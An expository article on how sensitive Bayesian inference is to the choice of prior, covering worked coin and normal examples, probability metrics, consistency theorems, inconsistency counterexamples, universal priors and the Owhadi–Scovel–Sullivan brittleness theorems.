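# How Sensitive Bayesian Inference Is to the Choice of Prior, and the Case for Robust Alternatives to a Single Prior

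## What goes into a Bayesian analysis, and what would make it robust?

Bayesian inference is a statistical method that uses probabilities to express someone's uncertainty about an unknown quantity, and a fixed rule to revise those probabilities when data arrive. The rule goes back to Thomas Bayes, whose theorem was published after his death in the eighteenth century, and to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who applied it across the sciences. Bayesian inference became practical for complicated models only in the late twentieth century, when computers could approximate the answers by simulation.

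Bayes' rule starts from a probability distribution that the analyst chooses before the data come in. Two people who start from different distributions can draw different conclusions from the same data. Statisticians have long studied how much those conclusions can differ. In the 2010s, mathematicians proved that in some settings, tiny changes to the starting assumptions can produce almost any conclusion.

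### The parts of the calculation

Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025), in *The Bayesian Way*, give the rule in its standard form. Write θ for whatever is unknown and y for the data. Then

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) × p(θ) / Z

Here p(θ) is the *prior*, the analyst's distribution over the unknown θ before seeing the data. The *likelihood*, p(y | θ), is the probability of the observed data under each value of θ, and choosing it means choosing a statistical model. The result, p(θ | y), is the *posterior*. Z is the *evidence*, the likelihood averaged over the prior. It is the same for every θ, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

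*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) illustrates the rule with a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads while the other 101 are fair. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. How likely is it that this coin is the one that always lands heads?

The prior probability of the odd coin is 1/102, a little under 1%. Its likelihood is 1 because it always lands heads, while a fair coin produces ten heads with probability 1/1024. The evidence is (1/102) × 1 + (101/102) × (1/1024), or about 0.0108. Dividing 1/102 by that number gives a posterior of about 0.91.

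*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses the bag to introduce more general terms. Each coin is a probability distribution over outcomes. The bag is the *model class*, the set of distributions that the analysis treats as possible. The coin in the person's hand is the *data-generating distribution*, the one the data come from. The *quantity of interest* is the number the analyst wants to know, such as a mean or the probability that a flood exceeds the height of a dam. For the coin, it might be the chance of heads on the next flip, which is 0.505 under the prior and 0.955 under the posterior.

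Most real problems have a continuum of possibilities instead of 102. In a common textbook case, which Sosa and colleagues work through, measurements follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an unknown mean and a variance of 1. If the prior for that mean is also normal, centred on 0 with variance 1, and four measurements average 2, the posterior is normal with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. The prior carries exactly as much weight as one extra measurement. Moving the prior's centre from 0 to 0.1 raises the posterior mean from 1.6 to 1.62.

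### Robustness and consistency

Small errors also have little effect on the answer in the bag-of-coins example. Suppose the analyst miscounts the coins as 100 and assumes the ordinary ones are fair, when they actually land heads 49% of the time. The analyst gets 0.912, whereas the true count and bias would have given 0.925. *Robustness* means that small changes in the prior, the model or the data cause only small changes in the conclusion.

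If the analyst makes a gross error and believes the bag holds a million coins, the posterior probability of the odd coin after ten heads is about 0.1%, which is badly wrong. But every further head doubles the odds in its favour, so the posterior rises to about 51% after twenty heads and 99.9% after thirty. This recovery is called *consistency*, which means that the posterior concentrates on the data-generating distribution as data accumulate.

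Robustness and the ability to learn from data are separate properties, and a method can have either one without the other. A method that ignores the data and repeats the prior is perfectly robust, because a small change in the prior changes the answer by only that amount, but it never learns anything. Owhadi and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule behaves this way when every distribution in the model class gives the observed data the same probability.

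In the opposite case, the analyst who gives the odd coin one chance in a million has a colleague who is certain that all the coins are fair. Their priors differ by a millionth. After thirty heads, she is 99.9% sure that she is looking at the odd coin, while he still gives it a probability of zero, because zero times any likelihood is zero. Her analysis is consistent, but a prior almost indistinguishable from hers leads to the opposite conclusion.

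The usual advice, called Cromwell's rule, is to give every possibility some prior probability. This is enough for a small bag of coins, because if each coin starts at 1/102, a change of a millionth cannot reduce any coin's probability to zero. But if an unknown mean could be any real number, then however small a change we allow, some stretch of the number line has less prior probability than that, and the change can reduce it to zero. Owhadi and colleagues therefore conclude that no prior over such an unbounded range is fully robust, even if it is consistent. In *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2014) go further and argue that the conditions that guarantee consistency can themselves produce non-robustness.

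### What counts as a small change

Saying that two priors "differ by a millionth" assumes one of many ways to measure the difference. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, compare ten of these measures, three of which matter for the dispute over Bayesian robustness.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It ranges from 0 to 1. If losses also lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss of any action differs between the two distributions by at most this distance.

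*Prokhorov distance* is more lenient and never exceeds total variation distance, because it also counts distributions as close when their probability sits in nearly the same places. Two distributions are within ε of each other if the probability of any event under one is at most ε more than the probability under the other of that event widened by a margin of ε. If one distribution puts all its probability on 0 and another puts all of it on 0.001, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, because the event "exactly zero" is certain under one and impossible under the other. Their Prokhorov distance is 0.001, which is the more sensible figure for anyone whose instrument rounds to two decimals.

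*Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* is the expected logarithm of the ratio between two densities, with the expectation taken under the first. It is not symmetric, and it is infinite whenever the first distribution gives positive probability to an event that the second gives zero. In an example from Gibbs and Su, one fair die has 1,000 faces and another has only the first 999. The dice are only 1/1000 apart in total variation, because no event differs in probability by more than that. But the KL divergence from the first to the second is infinite, because face 1,000 can come up only on the first die. In the reverse direction, the divergence is about 0.001. Similarly, the priors of the two analysts with the million coins are a millionth apart in total variation, but the KL divergence from hers to his is infinite.

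Distributions that are close in KL divergence are also close in total variation, but the dice example shows that the reverse is not always true. A claim that an analysis is robust to small changes therefore means little unless the distance is specified. If two priors are close in total variation, their expected losses are close before the data arrive but may not be afterwards, because Bayes' rule divides by the evidence, which can be tiny.

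### When the truth is not in the bag

So far we have assumed that the coin came from the bag as described. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model correctly specified if some value of θ gives exactly the distribution that the data came from. If no value does, the model is *misspecified*.

Suppose the coin actually lands heads 90% of the time, unlike any coin in the bag the analyst assumes. Ten flips will all land heads about a third of the time, and the analyst will then be 91% sure of having the always-heads coin. The first tail rules that coin out and leaves all the posterior probability on the fair ones, so the analyst will put the chance of heads at 0.5 from then on, whatever later flips show. Jewson points out that a prior's influence usually fades as data accumulate, at least in models with finitely many parameters, but more data generally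 do not fix a wrong model.

A misspecified model can be badly wrong about features of the data that the analyst hasn't checked. Owhadi and colleagues consider an analyst who fits a normal curve to data from some other distribution. With enough data, the fitted curve has the right mean and standard deviation, but many distributions share those two numbers and give very different probabilities to rare events. For an outcome at least six standard deviations from the mean, the largest probability compatible with a given mean and standard deviation is about 14 million times what the normal curve gives. They concede that this comparison is almost perversely extreme, since moderate amounts of data from a distribution that reaches this maximum would look nothing like a normal curve. A distribution with an ordinary-looking middle and somewhat fatter tails is a more realistic worry, and much harder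 to detect. Although statistical tests can reveal that a model is wrong, a wrong model can also pass them.

### Why nobody can supply a complete prior

An analyst can try to get the prior right by asking people who know the subject, a process called *elicitation*. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Prior knowledge elicitation* that an expert on the subject usually answers questions and an analyst, sometimes with software, turns the answers into a distribution. They find that specifying a prior is often difficult even for statistical experts, and that only a tiny fraction of the people who regularly build Bayesian models use elicitation tools. Most rely on experience, published recommendations and ad hoc adjustment. Their explanations, which they admit rest partly on their own impressions, include a lack of methods that work for arbitrary models and of tools that fit into the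 software modellers already use.

Specifying a full prior would be hard even with better software, because a prior over a continuous quantity fixes the probability that it lies below 0.2, below 0.21, below 0.211 and so on without end. Jewson concludes that eliciting these "infinitely many probability statements" is never feasible in the time a real problem allows. According to Pitcan (2026), in *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation*, people instead supply a few quantiles or probabilities, and occasionally a mean. The analyst then picks a convenient family of curves and finds the member that fits best. Pitcan proposes asking experts for example values and how plausible each one is, which may be easier for them but still produces a finite list.

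The documentation of an R package for this task, *bayprior* (2026), contains a typical case. An expert on some treatment believes there is a 25% chance that its response rate is below 0.20, a 60% chance that it is below 0.35 and an 80% chance that it is below 0.50. The package fits a full distribution to those three statements. The statements alone are compatible with an average response rate anywhere from 0.24 to about 0.47, depending on how the probability is spread within each interval. They also allow the chance of a rate above 0.8 to be anything from zero to 20%. The fitted distribution has one specific value for each of these quantities, although the expert gave neither.

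An analyst worried about this can rerun the calculation with a few other priors from the same family. Owhadi and colleagues warn that this tests less than it seems to. Priors in one family tend to have the same general shape, so if one has thin tails, they probably all do, and all will assign very little probability to a catastrophe. The shift from 0 to 0.1 in the normal example was this kind of change, since it moved the prior's centre without changing its shape.

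### From a posterior to an action

People usually want a posterior so they can choose an action. The standard method starts with a *loss*, a number for how bad each action would be in each possible state of the world. The analyst averages each action's loss over the posterior and takes the action with the smallest average. If the action is to report an estimate and the loss is squared error, the best estimate is the posterior mean.

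Sosa and colleagues present the classic argument for this recipe: anyone whose preferences satisfy five axioms must act as if minimising expected loss under a single probability distribution, and must revise that distribution by Bayes' rule. One of the axioms requires that every event can be matched with a reference event of exactly equal probability. An expert who can offer only three rough statements about a response rate cannot make such exact matches. The argument covers what to do with a precise prior, but elicitation does not give her one.

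The best action can also be more sensitive to the prior than the posterior is. In the 102-coin example, suppose the analyst must decide whether to accuse the coin's owner of cheating. A false accusation carries a loss of 10, and letting a cheat go carries a loss of 1. With a posterior probability of 0.910 that the owner is cheating, accusing has an expected loss of 0.898 and staying silent 0.910, so she should accuse. If the bag held two more fair coins, the posterior would fall to 0.909, the expected losses would be 0.914 and 0.909, and she should stay silent. A change of less than 0.002 in the posterior reverses the decision, but only because the two actions had nearly equal expected losses. An analyst who missed the extra coins and accused the owner would add about 0.005 to her expected loss.

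## When does the prior still matter after a lot of data?

People who worry about the choice of prior are usually told to collect more data. In the million-coin example, thirty heads were enough to overcome a prior that had the odds badly wrong. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage made the classic statement of this view in 1963, arguing that the data often determine a person's final opinion so completely that the details of the prior need no attention. In his book *Likelihood*, the statistician A. W. F. Edwards (no relation to Ward) wrote that people sometimes defend Bayesian methods by claiming that the prior hardly affects the posterior once there is a moderate amount of data. He responded, in a line Owhadi and colleagues quote, "The less said about this 'defence' the better."

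Two theorems support the reassurance, each under conditions that fail in some common problems.

### When data overwhelm the prior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies to models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal curve centred on an estimate that depends only on the data. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. The limit does not depend on the prior, so analysts with different priors end up with nearly the same posterior, as measured by total variation distance.

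Aad van der Vaart's textbook chapter *Bayes Procedures* gives the conditions under which the prior stops mattering as data accumulate. The data must be independent draws from a distribution in the model, and the true parameter value must lie inside the permitted range, not on its edge. The probabilities must vary smoothly with the parameters, and the data must carry information about every parameter. With enough data, some statistical test must be able to distinguish the true value from all values more than a given distance away. The prior must have a continuous, positive density at the true value. When the number of observations, n, is large, the likelihood is negligible outside a window about 1/√n wide. A continuous prior is almost constant across that window, and a constant cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the evidence.

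The second theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, concerns predictions. If one analyst rules out every event that a second analyst rules out, by giving it zero probability, then the first is certain that their forecasts of the whole future will converge in total variation as they watch the same data. If they rule out exactly the same events, both are certain of this. The two analysts with the million coins satisfy the condition in one direction only. The man who is sure that all the coins are fair expects his colleague to come to agree with him, while she thinks there is one chance in a million that they will disagree forever. *Compatible Measures and Merging* shows that weaker conditions are enough if the analysts only need to agree about the near future most of the time.

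Agreement can also be slow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an economics teaching project, simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One first expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. After 600 flips, their probabilities for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, but their forecasts of all future flips are still 0.23 apart in total variation. That distance shrinks roughly as 5.85/√n, so reaching 0.01 would take about 340,000 flips. Even in a model with one parameter, then, whether the prior still matters depends on what is being predicted.

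### One surprising observation

With little data, the shape of a prior can matter a great deal. A standard example comes from James Berger's 1985 textbook on decision theory. An expert thinks an unknown θ is equally likely to be positive or negative, and gives it an even chance of lying between −1 and 1. A normal prior with variance 2.19 fits these beliefs. So does a standard *Cauchy distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. An analyst then takes one measurement of θ, with an error variance of 1.

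| Measurement | Posterior mean, normal prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| 4.5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.8 |

*Robust prior illustration* explains that a normal prior always shrinks the measurement by the same fraction, here 31%, however far it is from zero. A Cauchy prior shrinks it by a smaller fraction as it gets further from zero. The normal prior gives only a 0.2% probability that θ is more than 4.5 from zero, while the Cauchy prior gives 14%. The expert's statements do not determine which prior is right.

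A hundred measurements averaging 4.5 would bring the two posterior means to about 4.48 and 4.50, as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem suggests. But many problems have only a few observations for each unknown. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (2025) discusses the "Clemente problem", named after the baseball player Roberto Clemente. Estimating many players' batting averages together using a normal prior pulls the estimate for an exceptional batter too far towards the average. The paper recommends heavy-tailed priors, which have less influence when they conflict with the data. Such priors also have a drawback, since the Cauchy prior in the table shrinks small measurements more than the normal prior does.

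A conflict between prior and data also makes the posterior more sensitive to small changes in the prior. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) measures this sensitivity by dividing the highest value of the likelihood by its average over the prior. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data* (2015) calculates this ratio for twenty measurements and a normal prior centred on 0.5, where the prior and each measurement have variance 1. The ratio is 4.7 when the data agree with the prior and about 2,097 when the measurements average 4.09.

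Suppose the analyst replaces a thousandth of the prior with some other distribution. The replacement can account for at most 0.5% of the posterior in the first case and as much as 68% in the second. Even so, the most damaging replacement would move the posterior mean only from 3.92 to about 4.14, roughly one posterior standard deviation.

### Testing whether a value is exactly zero

Some questions remain sensitive to the prior even when the estimate does not. One is whether a *point null* is true, meaning the hypothesis that a parameter has one exact value, such as a drug having no effect. Suppose there are n measurements of θ, each with variance 1, and their average is x̄. Under the null, θ is exactly 0, and under the alternative, θ has a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation τ. The *Bayes factor* is the evidence under the null divided by the evidence under the alternative. Multiplying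 the prior odds of the null by the Bayes factor gives its posterior odds.

Under the null, x̄ follows a normal distribution with variance 1/n. Under the alternative, the uncertainty about θ adds to the measurement error, and the variance is τ² + 1/n. Dividing the first density by the second at the observed average gives

B = √(1 + nτ²) × exp[−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²)]

where z = x̄√n is the number of standard errors between the average and zero. Take 100 measurements with an average of 0.25, so that z = 2.5. With τ = 1, the square root is about 10.05 and the exponential about 0.045, so B is 0.46. With τ = 10, the square root is about 100 while the exponential barely changes, and B is 4.4. If the two hypotheses start with equal probability, the null ends up with a probability of 31% under the first prior and 81% under the second.

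The estimate of θ under the alternative hardly differs between the two priors (0.248 and 0.250). But the wider prior spreads its probability over values of θ that fit the data very badly, so the evidence for the alternative falls almost tenfold. A conventional significance test gives a p-value of 0.012 in both cases and rejects the null. This conflict is called the *Jeffreys–Lindley paradox*. For a fixed p-value, it gets worse as the sample grows, because B increases in proportion to √n.

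If the true effect is 0.25, however, z also grows with the sample size. With 400 measurements averaging 0.25, z is 5 and the two Bayes factors are about 0.00008 and 0.0007. They still differ by a factor of nearly ten, which more data will not remove, but both analysts now reject the null. The width of the prior therefore changes the conclusion only when the evidence is fairly close to balanced.

The conflict also depends on giving an exact value its own lump of probability. In *Reconciling Bayesian and Frequentist Evidence in the One-Sided Testing Problem*, Casella and Berger (1987) studied tests of whether a parameter lies above or below a threshold, and found that for many classes of priors the smallest possible posterior probability of the null equals the p-value. In the example with 100 measurements, the posterior probability that θ is negative is about 0.6% under either of the two normal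 priors, with no lump at zero. An analyst who doubts that any drug has an effect of exactly zero can instead ask whether the effect is negative.

### Infinitely many parameters

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem requires a fixed number of parameters, but in many models the unknown is a whole distribution or curve. The simplest case is a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with an unknown probability. For an ordinary die, the posterior converges to the true probabilities as long as the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of them. In 1963 David Freedman showed that this condition is not enough for the infinite die. In his example, which Diaconis and Freedman retell, the true distribution is geometric with parameter 1/4, so the average roll is 4. The prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of that distribution, but the posterior converges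 to a geometric distribution with parameter 3/4, whose average roll is 4/3.

A simple prior can fail in the same way. Suppose it gives probability one half to the wrong distribution and divides the rest among truncated copies of the true one, which stop at face 1, 2, 3 and so on. The copies that stop late are extremely close to the truth, but a single roll above a copy's last face eliminates it. Suppose also that the copy that stops at face k has prior weight proportional to e^(−e^k). After 1,000 rolls, the highest face so far is typically about 24. The surviving copies have a likelihood around e^2,200 times that of the wrong distribution, but their prior weight is about e^(−26 billion). More rolls make the problem worse, because each new highest face eliminates the surviving copies with the most weight.

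Anyone who looked at the average roll would notice that this posterior was wrong. Diaconis and Freedman report the standard Bayesian reaction, that nobody would ever use such a prior, and they admit that Freedman built his early examples "with malice aforethought". Joseph Doob had also proved in the 1940s that, for any prior, the posterior is consistent except when the truth lies in a set to which the prior gives probability zero. According to a textbook passage quoted in the forum essay *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, this is less reassuring when there are infinitely many parameters, because such a set can still be large by other standards and Doob's theorem gives no way to check whether a particular truth belongs to it.

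Diaconis and Freedman's 1986 examples are harder to dismiss, because they use a kind of prior that a practising statistician had proposed. They estimate the centre of a set of measurements whose errors are symmetric but have an unknown distribution. The centre has a normal prior. The error distribution has a *Dirichlet prior*, a standard prior over whole distributions, built here around a Cauchy distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the highest of them at zero, the Bayesian estimate never converges to the true centre. In large samples, it is close to a fixed wrong value about half the time and close to the negative of that value the other half. The mean and median of the measurements both converge to the true centre.

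This happens because the calculation behaves almost as if the errors followed the Cauchy base when no two measurements coincide. Suppose that half the measurements are near 2 and half near −2. For one measurement of each kind, the Cauchy likelihood is proportional to 1/25 if the centre is 0, but to 1/16 if the centre is 1.73. A centre near one cluster fits that cluster well, and the heavy tails keep the likelihood of the other cluster from falling too low. Each such pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 1.73 over the true centre, 0, by 25/16. A slight surplus of measurements on one side determines whether the estimate goes to 1.73 or −1.73. The heavy tails that cause this failure gave the more flexible answer in Berger's example.

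The same prior works well if the true error distribution has a single peak. Diaconis and Freedman also proved their result only for the limit of infinite data. They believed that large finite samples would behave similarly in problems with many parameters, but had not yet quantified this. They concluded that in smooth problems with few parameters, data overwhelm the details of the prior, while in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that even a prior that is consistent for the infinite die can become inconsistent after a seemingly small addition, a lump of probability on a single distribution, much like the lump used in a point-null test.

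### Priors over every computable hypothesis

If every choice of model and prior can be disputed, one might hope for a single prior that covers everything. *The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, another forum essay, describes the ideal as one "world prior" from which the right prior for each problem would follow. Ray Solomonoff proposed a formal candidate in the 1960s. It treats every computer program that generates data as a hypothesis and gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so simple hypotheses get more weight and no computable hypothesis gets zero.

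But the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the *reference machine* that runs it. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translation program. If that program is c bits long, switching to the imitating machine lengthens a hypothesis by at most about c bits and reduces its weight by at most a factor of about 2^c. This factor does not depend on the data, but it can be enormous. For example, someone could design a machine on which the one-bit program "1" means that the sun rises every day until tomorrow and then stops, and every other program starts with an extra 0. That hypothesis then has a weight of one half, and past sunrises are not evidence against it because it predicted all of them.

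The damage is limited for someone who only predicts. If the truth is computable, Solomonoff's method has an expected total squared error, over an infinite sequence of bits, of at most about 0.35 times the length of the shortest program for the truth. The extra 0 adds one bit to that program and so about 0.35 to the bound. One more sunrise rules out the strange hypothesis, and the predictions recover.

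An agent that acts on its predictions may not recover. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a prior of this type. They showed that a suitable reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any fixed pattern of behaviour. For example, suppose the pattern is to do nothing and rewards range from 0 to 1. The prior could give 99% of its weight to a world that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent takes any other action. The remaining 1% would be spread over all computable worlds in the ordinary way.

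As long as the agent does nothing, the two parts of the prior predict the same observations, so their weights stay at 99 to 1. Any other action has an expected reward of at most 0.01. If doing nothing offers more than that, the agent never tries anything else and never discovers that the threat is empty. Each choice is optimal under the agent's prior, which gives positive weight to every computable world, as Cromwell's rule requires. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does not help because it assumes that the data arrive regardless of what the analyst believes, but here the prior keeps the agent from collecting the data that would correct it.

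Nobody would choose this machine on purpose, and an agent forced to experiment occasionally would escape the trap. But there is no accepted definition of a natural reference machine, so ruling out bad machines takes a judgement that the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Can a rule choose the prior?

*Objective priors* come from a formal rule instead of someone's opinion. Jeffreys' rule gives more density to parameter values where a small change greatly alters the distribution of the data. Its result does not depend on whether the analyst describes a coin by its probability of heads or by its odds, whereas a prior that is flat on the probability is not flat on the odds. José Bernardo's *reference priors* maximise the information that the data are expected to add, and they agree with Jeffreys' rule in simple problems with one parameter.

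Jeffreys' rule and reference priors both derive the prior from the model, so part of the choice of prior becomes a choice of model. Suppose someone flips a coin ten times and only the last flip lands heads. If the plan was to flip ten times, Jeffreys' rule leads to a posterior mean of 0.136 for the probability of heads. If the plan was to flip until the first head, the posterior mean is 0.095, even though the flips are the same and the likelihoods differ only by a constant factor. With several parameters, a reference prior also depends on which of them the analyst cares about most.

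Many objective priors are *improper*, meaning their total probability is infinite. This often does no harm in estimation, but it breaks the test of a point null. As τ grows without limit in the formula for B, so does the Bayes factor, and the test favors the null whatever the data are. Jeffreys himself used a proper Cauchy prior for such tests, whose width the analyst still has to choose.

A *hierarchical prior* treats a setting such as τ as another unknown, with a prior of its own. This helps when the data contain information about the setting. With hundreds of baseball players, the analyst can estimate how much true batting ability varies instead of guessing. But the data in a test of a single mean contain very little information about τ, so the result still depends on the prior chosen for τ. If that prior makes τ equally likely to be 1 or 10, the Bayes factor in the earlier example is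 0.83, which slightly favours an effect. If it gives τ a 90% chance of being 10, the Bayes factor is 2.4, which favours the null.

The details of the layers can also determine whether estimates from a hierarchical prior are consistent, meaning that they converge to the truth as data accumulate. *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1998) studies predictions of an outcome from a long list of yes-or-no characteristics. Its prior mixes layers, the first using one characteristic, the second using two, and so on. The estimates are consistent whatever the true relationship if the distributions inside the layers are normal, but usually inconsistent if they are flat, even though flat distributions might look like the more neutral choice.

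*The trouble with Bayes (draft)* describes a similar difficulty in a medical example with 10,000 equally common kinds of patient. Each kind has its own unknown survival rate, and each rate gets an independent flat prior. Together, these priors imply near-certainty that the average survival rate is close to 50%, because the high and low rates average out, even though each prior seems to express complete ignorance. If 80 out of 100 patients survive, all of different kinds, the estimate of the average rises only from 50% to 50.1%.

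The essay's hierarchical repair draws the average from a flat prior, then draws the individual rates around it. The estimate of the average now responds to the data as it should. But the same problem can return for a subgroup's average, so the analyst would have to anticipate every subgroup anyone might later ask about.

Diaconis and Freedman suggest checking a prior with their "what if" method. The analyst invents data, calculates the posterior, and revises the prior if she finds the posterior unacceptable. This would have exposed the problem with the Cauchy base if she had thought to invent measurements with three peaks.

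## What do the brittleness theorems prove?

Diaconis and Freedman's inconsistent estimates came from particular priors, and an analyst who knew about the problem could choose a different prior. Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan published more general results between 2013 and 2016. They showed how to take almost any Bayesian model of continuous data and construct a second model, arbitrarily close to the first, that leads to a completely different conclusion from the same data. They call this extreme sensitivity *brittleness*.

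There are two main theorems. The perturbation theorem concerns tiny changes to a model that the analyst has specified completely. The finite-information theorem applies when the analyst has specified only some features of the prior.

### Priors over data distributions

A Bayesian analysis normally has two ingredients, a prior for θ and a model that gives a data distribution for each θ. Owhadi and colleagues combine them into one probability distribution π over data distributions μ, and they call π the prior. In the normal example from the first section, drawing θ from the prior selects a curve at random, the one centred on θ, and the measurement is then drawn from that curve. A small change to π can alter a curve's weight or its shape. Most statisticians would call a change of shape a change to the model, so the theorems are as much about models as about priors.

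The analyst sees n measurements, each to a finite resolution δ. A recorded value of 0.5 means that the measurement lies less than δ from 0.5. Real instruments round in this way. Assuming finite resolution also avoids dividing by zero in Bayes' rule, because any exact value has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

Write B for the event that all n measurements fall in their recorded intervals. Its probability under μ is μⁿ(B), the product of the n interval probabilities. Write Φ(μ) for the quantity of interest, such as the mean of μ. The posterior value of Φ is then

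E[Φ | B] = E[Φ(μ) × μⁿ(B)] / E[μⁿ(B)]

where both averages on the right are over data distributions drawn from π. The denominator is the evidence.

Suppose the analyst accepts any prior in some class Π. The lower bound, L(Π | B), is the smallest posterior value that priors in the class can produce or come arbitrarily close to, and the upper bound, U(Π | B), is the largest. Both bounds exclude priors that give the observed data probability zero. In the coin example, an analyst might know only that the bag holds one odd coin and between 99 and 103 fair ones. After ten heads, the lower bound on the probability of the odd coin is 0.909 and the upper bound is 0.912, so the exact number of fair coins hardly matters. An analysis is brittle if the two bounds are as far apart as the quantity of interest allows.

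### Small changes to a complete model

The perturbation theorem starts from an ordinary model, with a data distribution μ(θ) for each θ and a prior for θ. The class Π(α) contains every prior made by replacing each μ(θ) with a distribution less than α away from it, where α is a chosen tolerance such as 0.001. The probabilities of the different values of θ stay the same.

The main condition is that

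sup μ(θ)[x − δ, x + δ] → 0 as δ → 0

where the supremum (the largest value, or the limit of the largest values) is over every x and every θ. In words, a sufficiently narrow interval has very little probability, wherever it is and whichever distribution in the model is true. Normal curves with a known variance satisfy this. A model that puts a lump of probability on a single value does not. Nor does a model that includes arbitrarily narrow normal curves, although Owhadi and colleagues note that a weaker condition is enough when there are many measurements.

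The conclusion is that for every α > 0 there is a threshold δ(α) > 0 such that, whenever δ is below the threshold,

L(Π(α) | B) ≤ ess inf Φ and U(Π(α) | B) ≥ ess sup Φ

for every number of measurements and every set of recorded values. The *essential infimum* and *essential supremum* are the ends of the range of Φ under the original prior, ignoring values that have prior probability zero. If the analyst has followed Cromwell's rule, this is the full range of Φ over the model. The rule that lets an analyst recover from a bad prior when the model is right therefore makes the bounds as wide as possible here.

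The proof slightly alters distributions in the model so that they rule out the observed data. If a distribution gives the interval around any one of the recorded values a probability below α, moving all of that probability elsewhere changes the distribution by less than α in total variation. The altered distribution gives the data probability zero, because the probability of the data is a product and one of its factors is now zero. The proof makes this change to every distribution in the model except those for which Φ is close to its maximum. Only these exceptions can still produce the data, so they receive all of the posterior probability, however little prior probability they had.

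This also shows that the conclusion holds whenever the largest probability the model gives to any interval of radius δ is below α. The number of measurements does not appear in this condition because erasing a single measurement is enough.

In the normal example, where the posterior mean was 1.6, suppose δ is 0.001. Then no curve in the model gives a recorded interval a probability above about 0.0008. If α is also 0.001, someone can therefore give the interval around the first measurement zero probability under every curve centred at 100 or below, and leave the other curves unchanged. No event changes in probability by more than 0.0008 under any curve, but the posterior mean is now slightly above 100. Further measurements cannot bring it down to 100 or below, because the first one has ruled out every curve centred there.

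Owhadi and colleagues prove the general version for Prokhorov distance. Their version for total variation also requires that the possible values of θ form a compact set, such as a closed interval, that the data distributions vary continuously with θ, and that the quantity of interest be the probability of a fixed event. Because total variation is the stricter distance, this version is more striking where it applies.

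The theorem covers more than posterior means. In *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* (2013), a less technical account, Owhadi and Scovel note that Φ can be any measurable function of the data distribution, including a median, a higher moment or the probability of a flood. They conclude that, without a separate check on accuracy, a Bayesian answer for a complex system has about the same guarantee as an arbitrary point between the smallest and largest possible values.

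That conclusion depends on treating every model in Π(α) as a serious possibility. The theorem shows that some nearby model gives an extreme answer, but not that most do. A change made without regard to the data would usually leave the interval around the first measurement almost untouched. Michael Evans, a statistician who reviewed some of this work for *Mathematical Reviews*, similarly said that estimates can perform as badly as possible, depending on the class of priors and how one measures robustness.

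### How a narrow notch moves the posterior

The construction does not have to make the data strictly impossible. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with two models of a measurement between 0 and 1, where the quantity of interest is the mean of the data distribution. In the first model, the density of a measurement at x is

f(x, θ) = (1 − θ)(1 + 1/θ)(1 − x)^(1/θ) + θ(1 + 1/(1 − θ))x^(1/(1 − θ))

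The formula mixes a curve that is highest at 0 with a curve that is highest at 1, in proportions 1 − θ and θ. Almost all the probability is near 0 when θ is near 0, and near 1 when θ is near 1. The prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1, so the expected value of the mean is 1/2. After a single measurement of 1/2, the posterior value of the mean is still 1/2, because the model is symmetric between the two ends of the interval.

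The second model is the same except in a narrow notch around 1/2, where the density is multiplied by 10⁻⁹ if θ is below 0.999 and unchanged if θ is 0.999 or more. A small rescaling makes the total probability one again. If the notch is a millionth wide, no event changes in probability by more than a millionth for any θ. Assume the analyst records the measurement finely enough for the whole recorded interval to lie inside the notch.

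The posterior probability of a range of θ is proportional to the density at 1/2 times the prior, summed over that range. In the first model, this sum is about 0.42 for θ below 0.999. The notch multiplies it by 10⁻⁹, leaving about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

When θ is above 0.999, the density at x = 1/2 is very close to 1 − θ, and almost all of it comes from the part of the formula that peaks at x = 0. Integrating 1 − θ from 0.999 to 1 gives 0.001²/2, or 5 × 10⁻⁷. The notch does not affect these values of θ, so the integral is the same in both models.

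| | Without the notch | With the notch |
|---|---|---|
| Total for θ below 0.999 | 0.42 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total for θ of 0.999 or more | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Posterior probability that θ is 0.999 or more | about 0.000001 | 0.999 |
| Posterior value of the mean | 0.5 | 0.998 |

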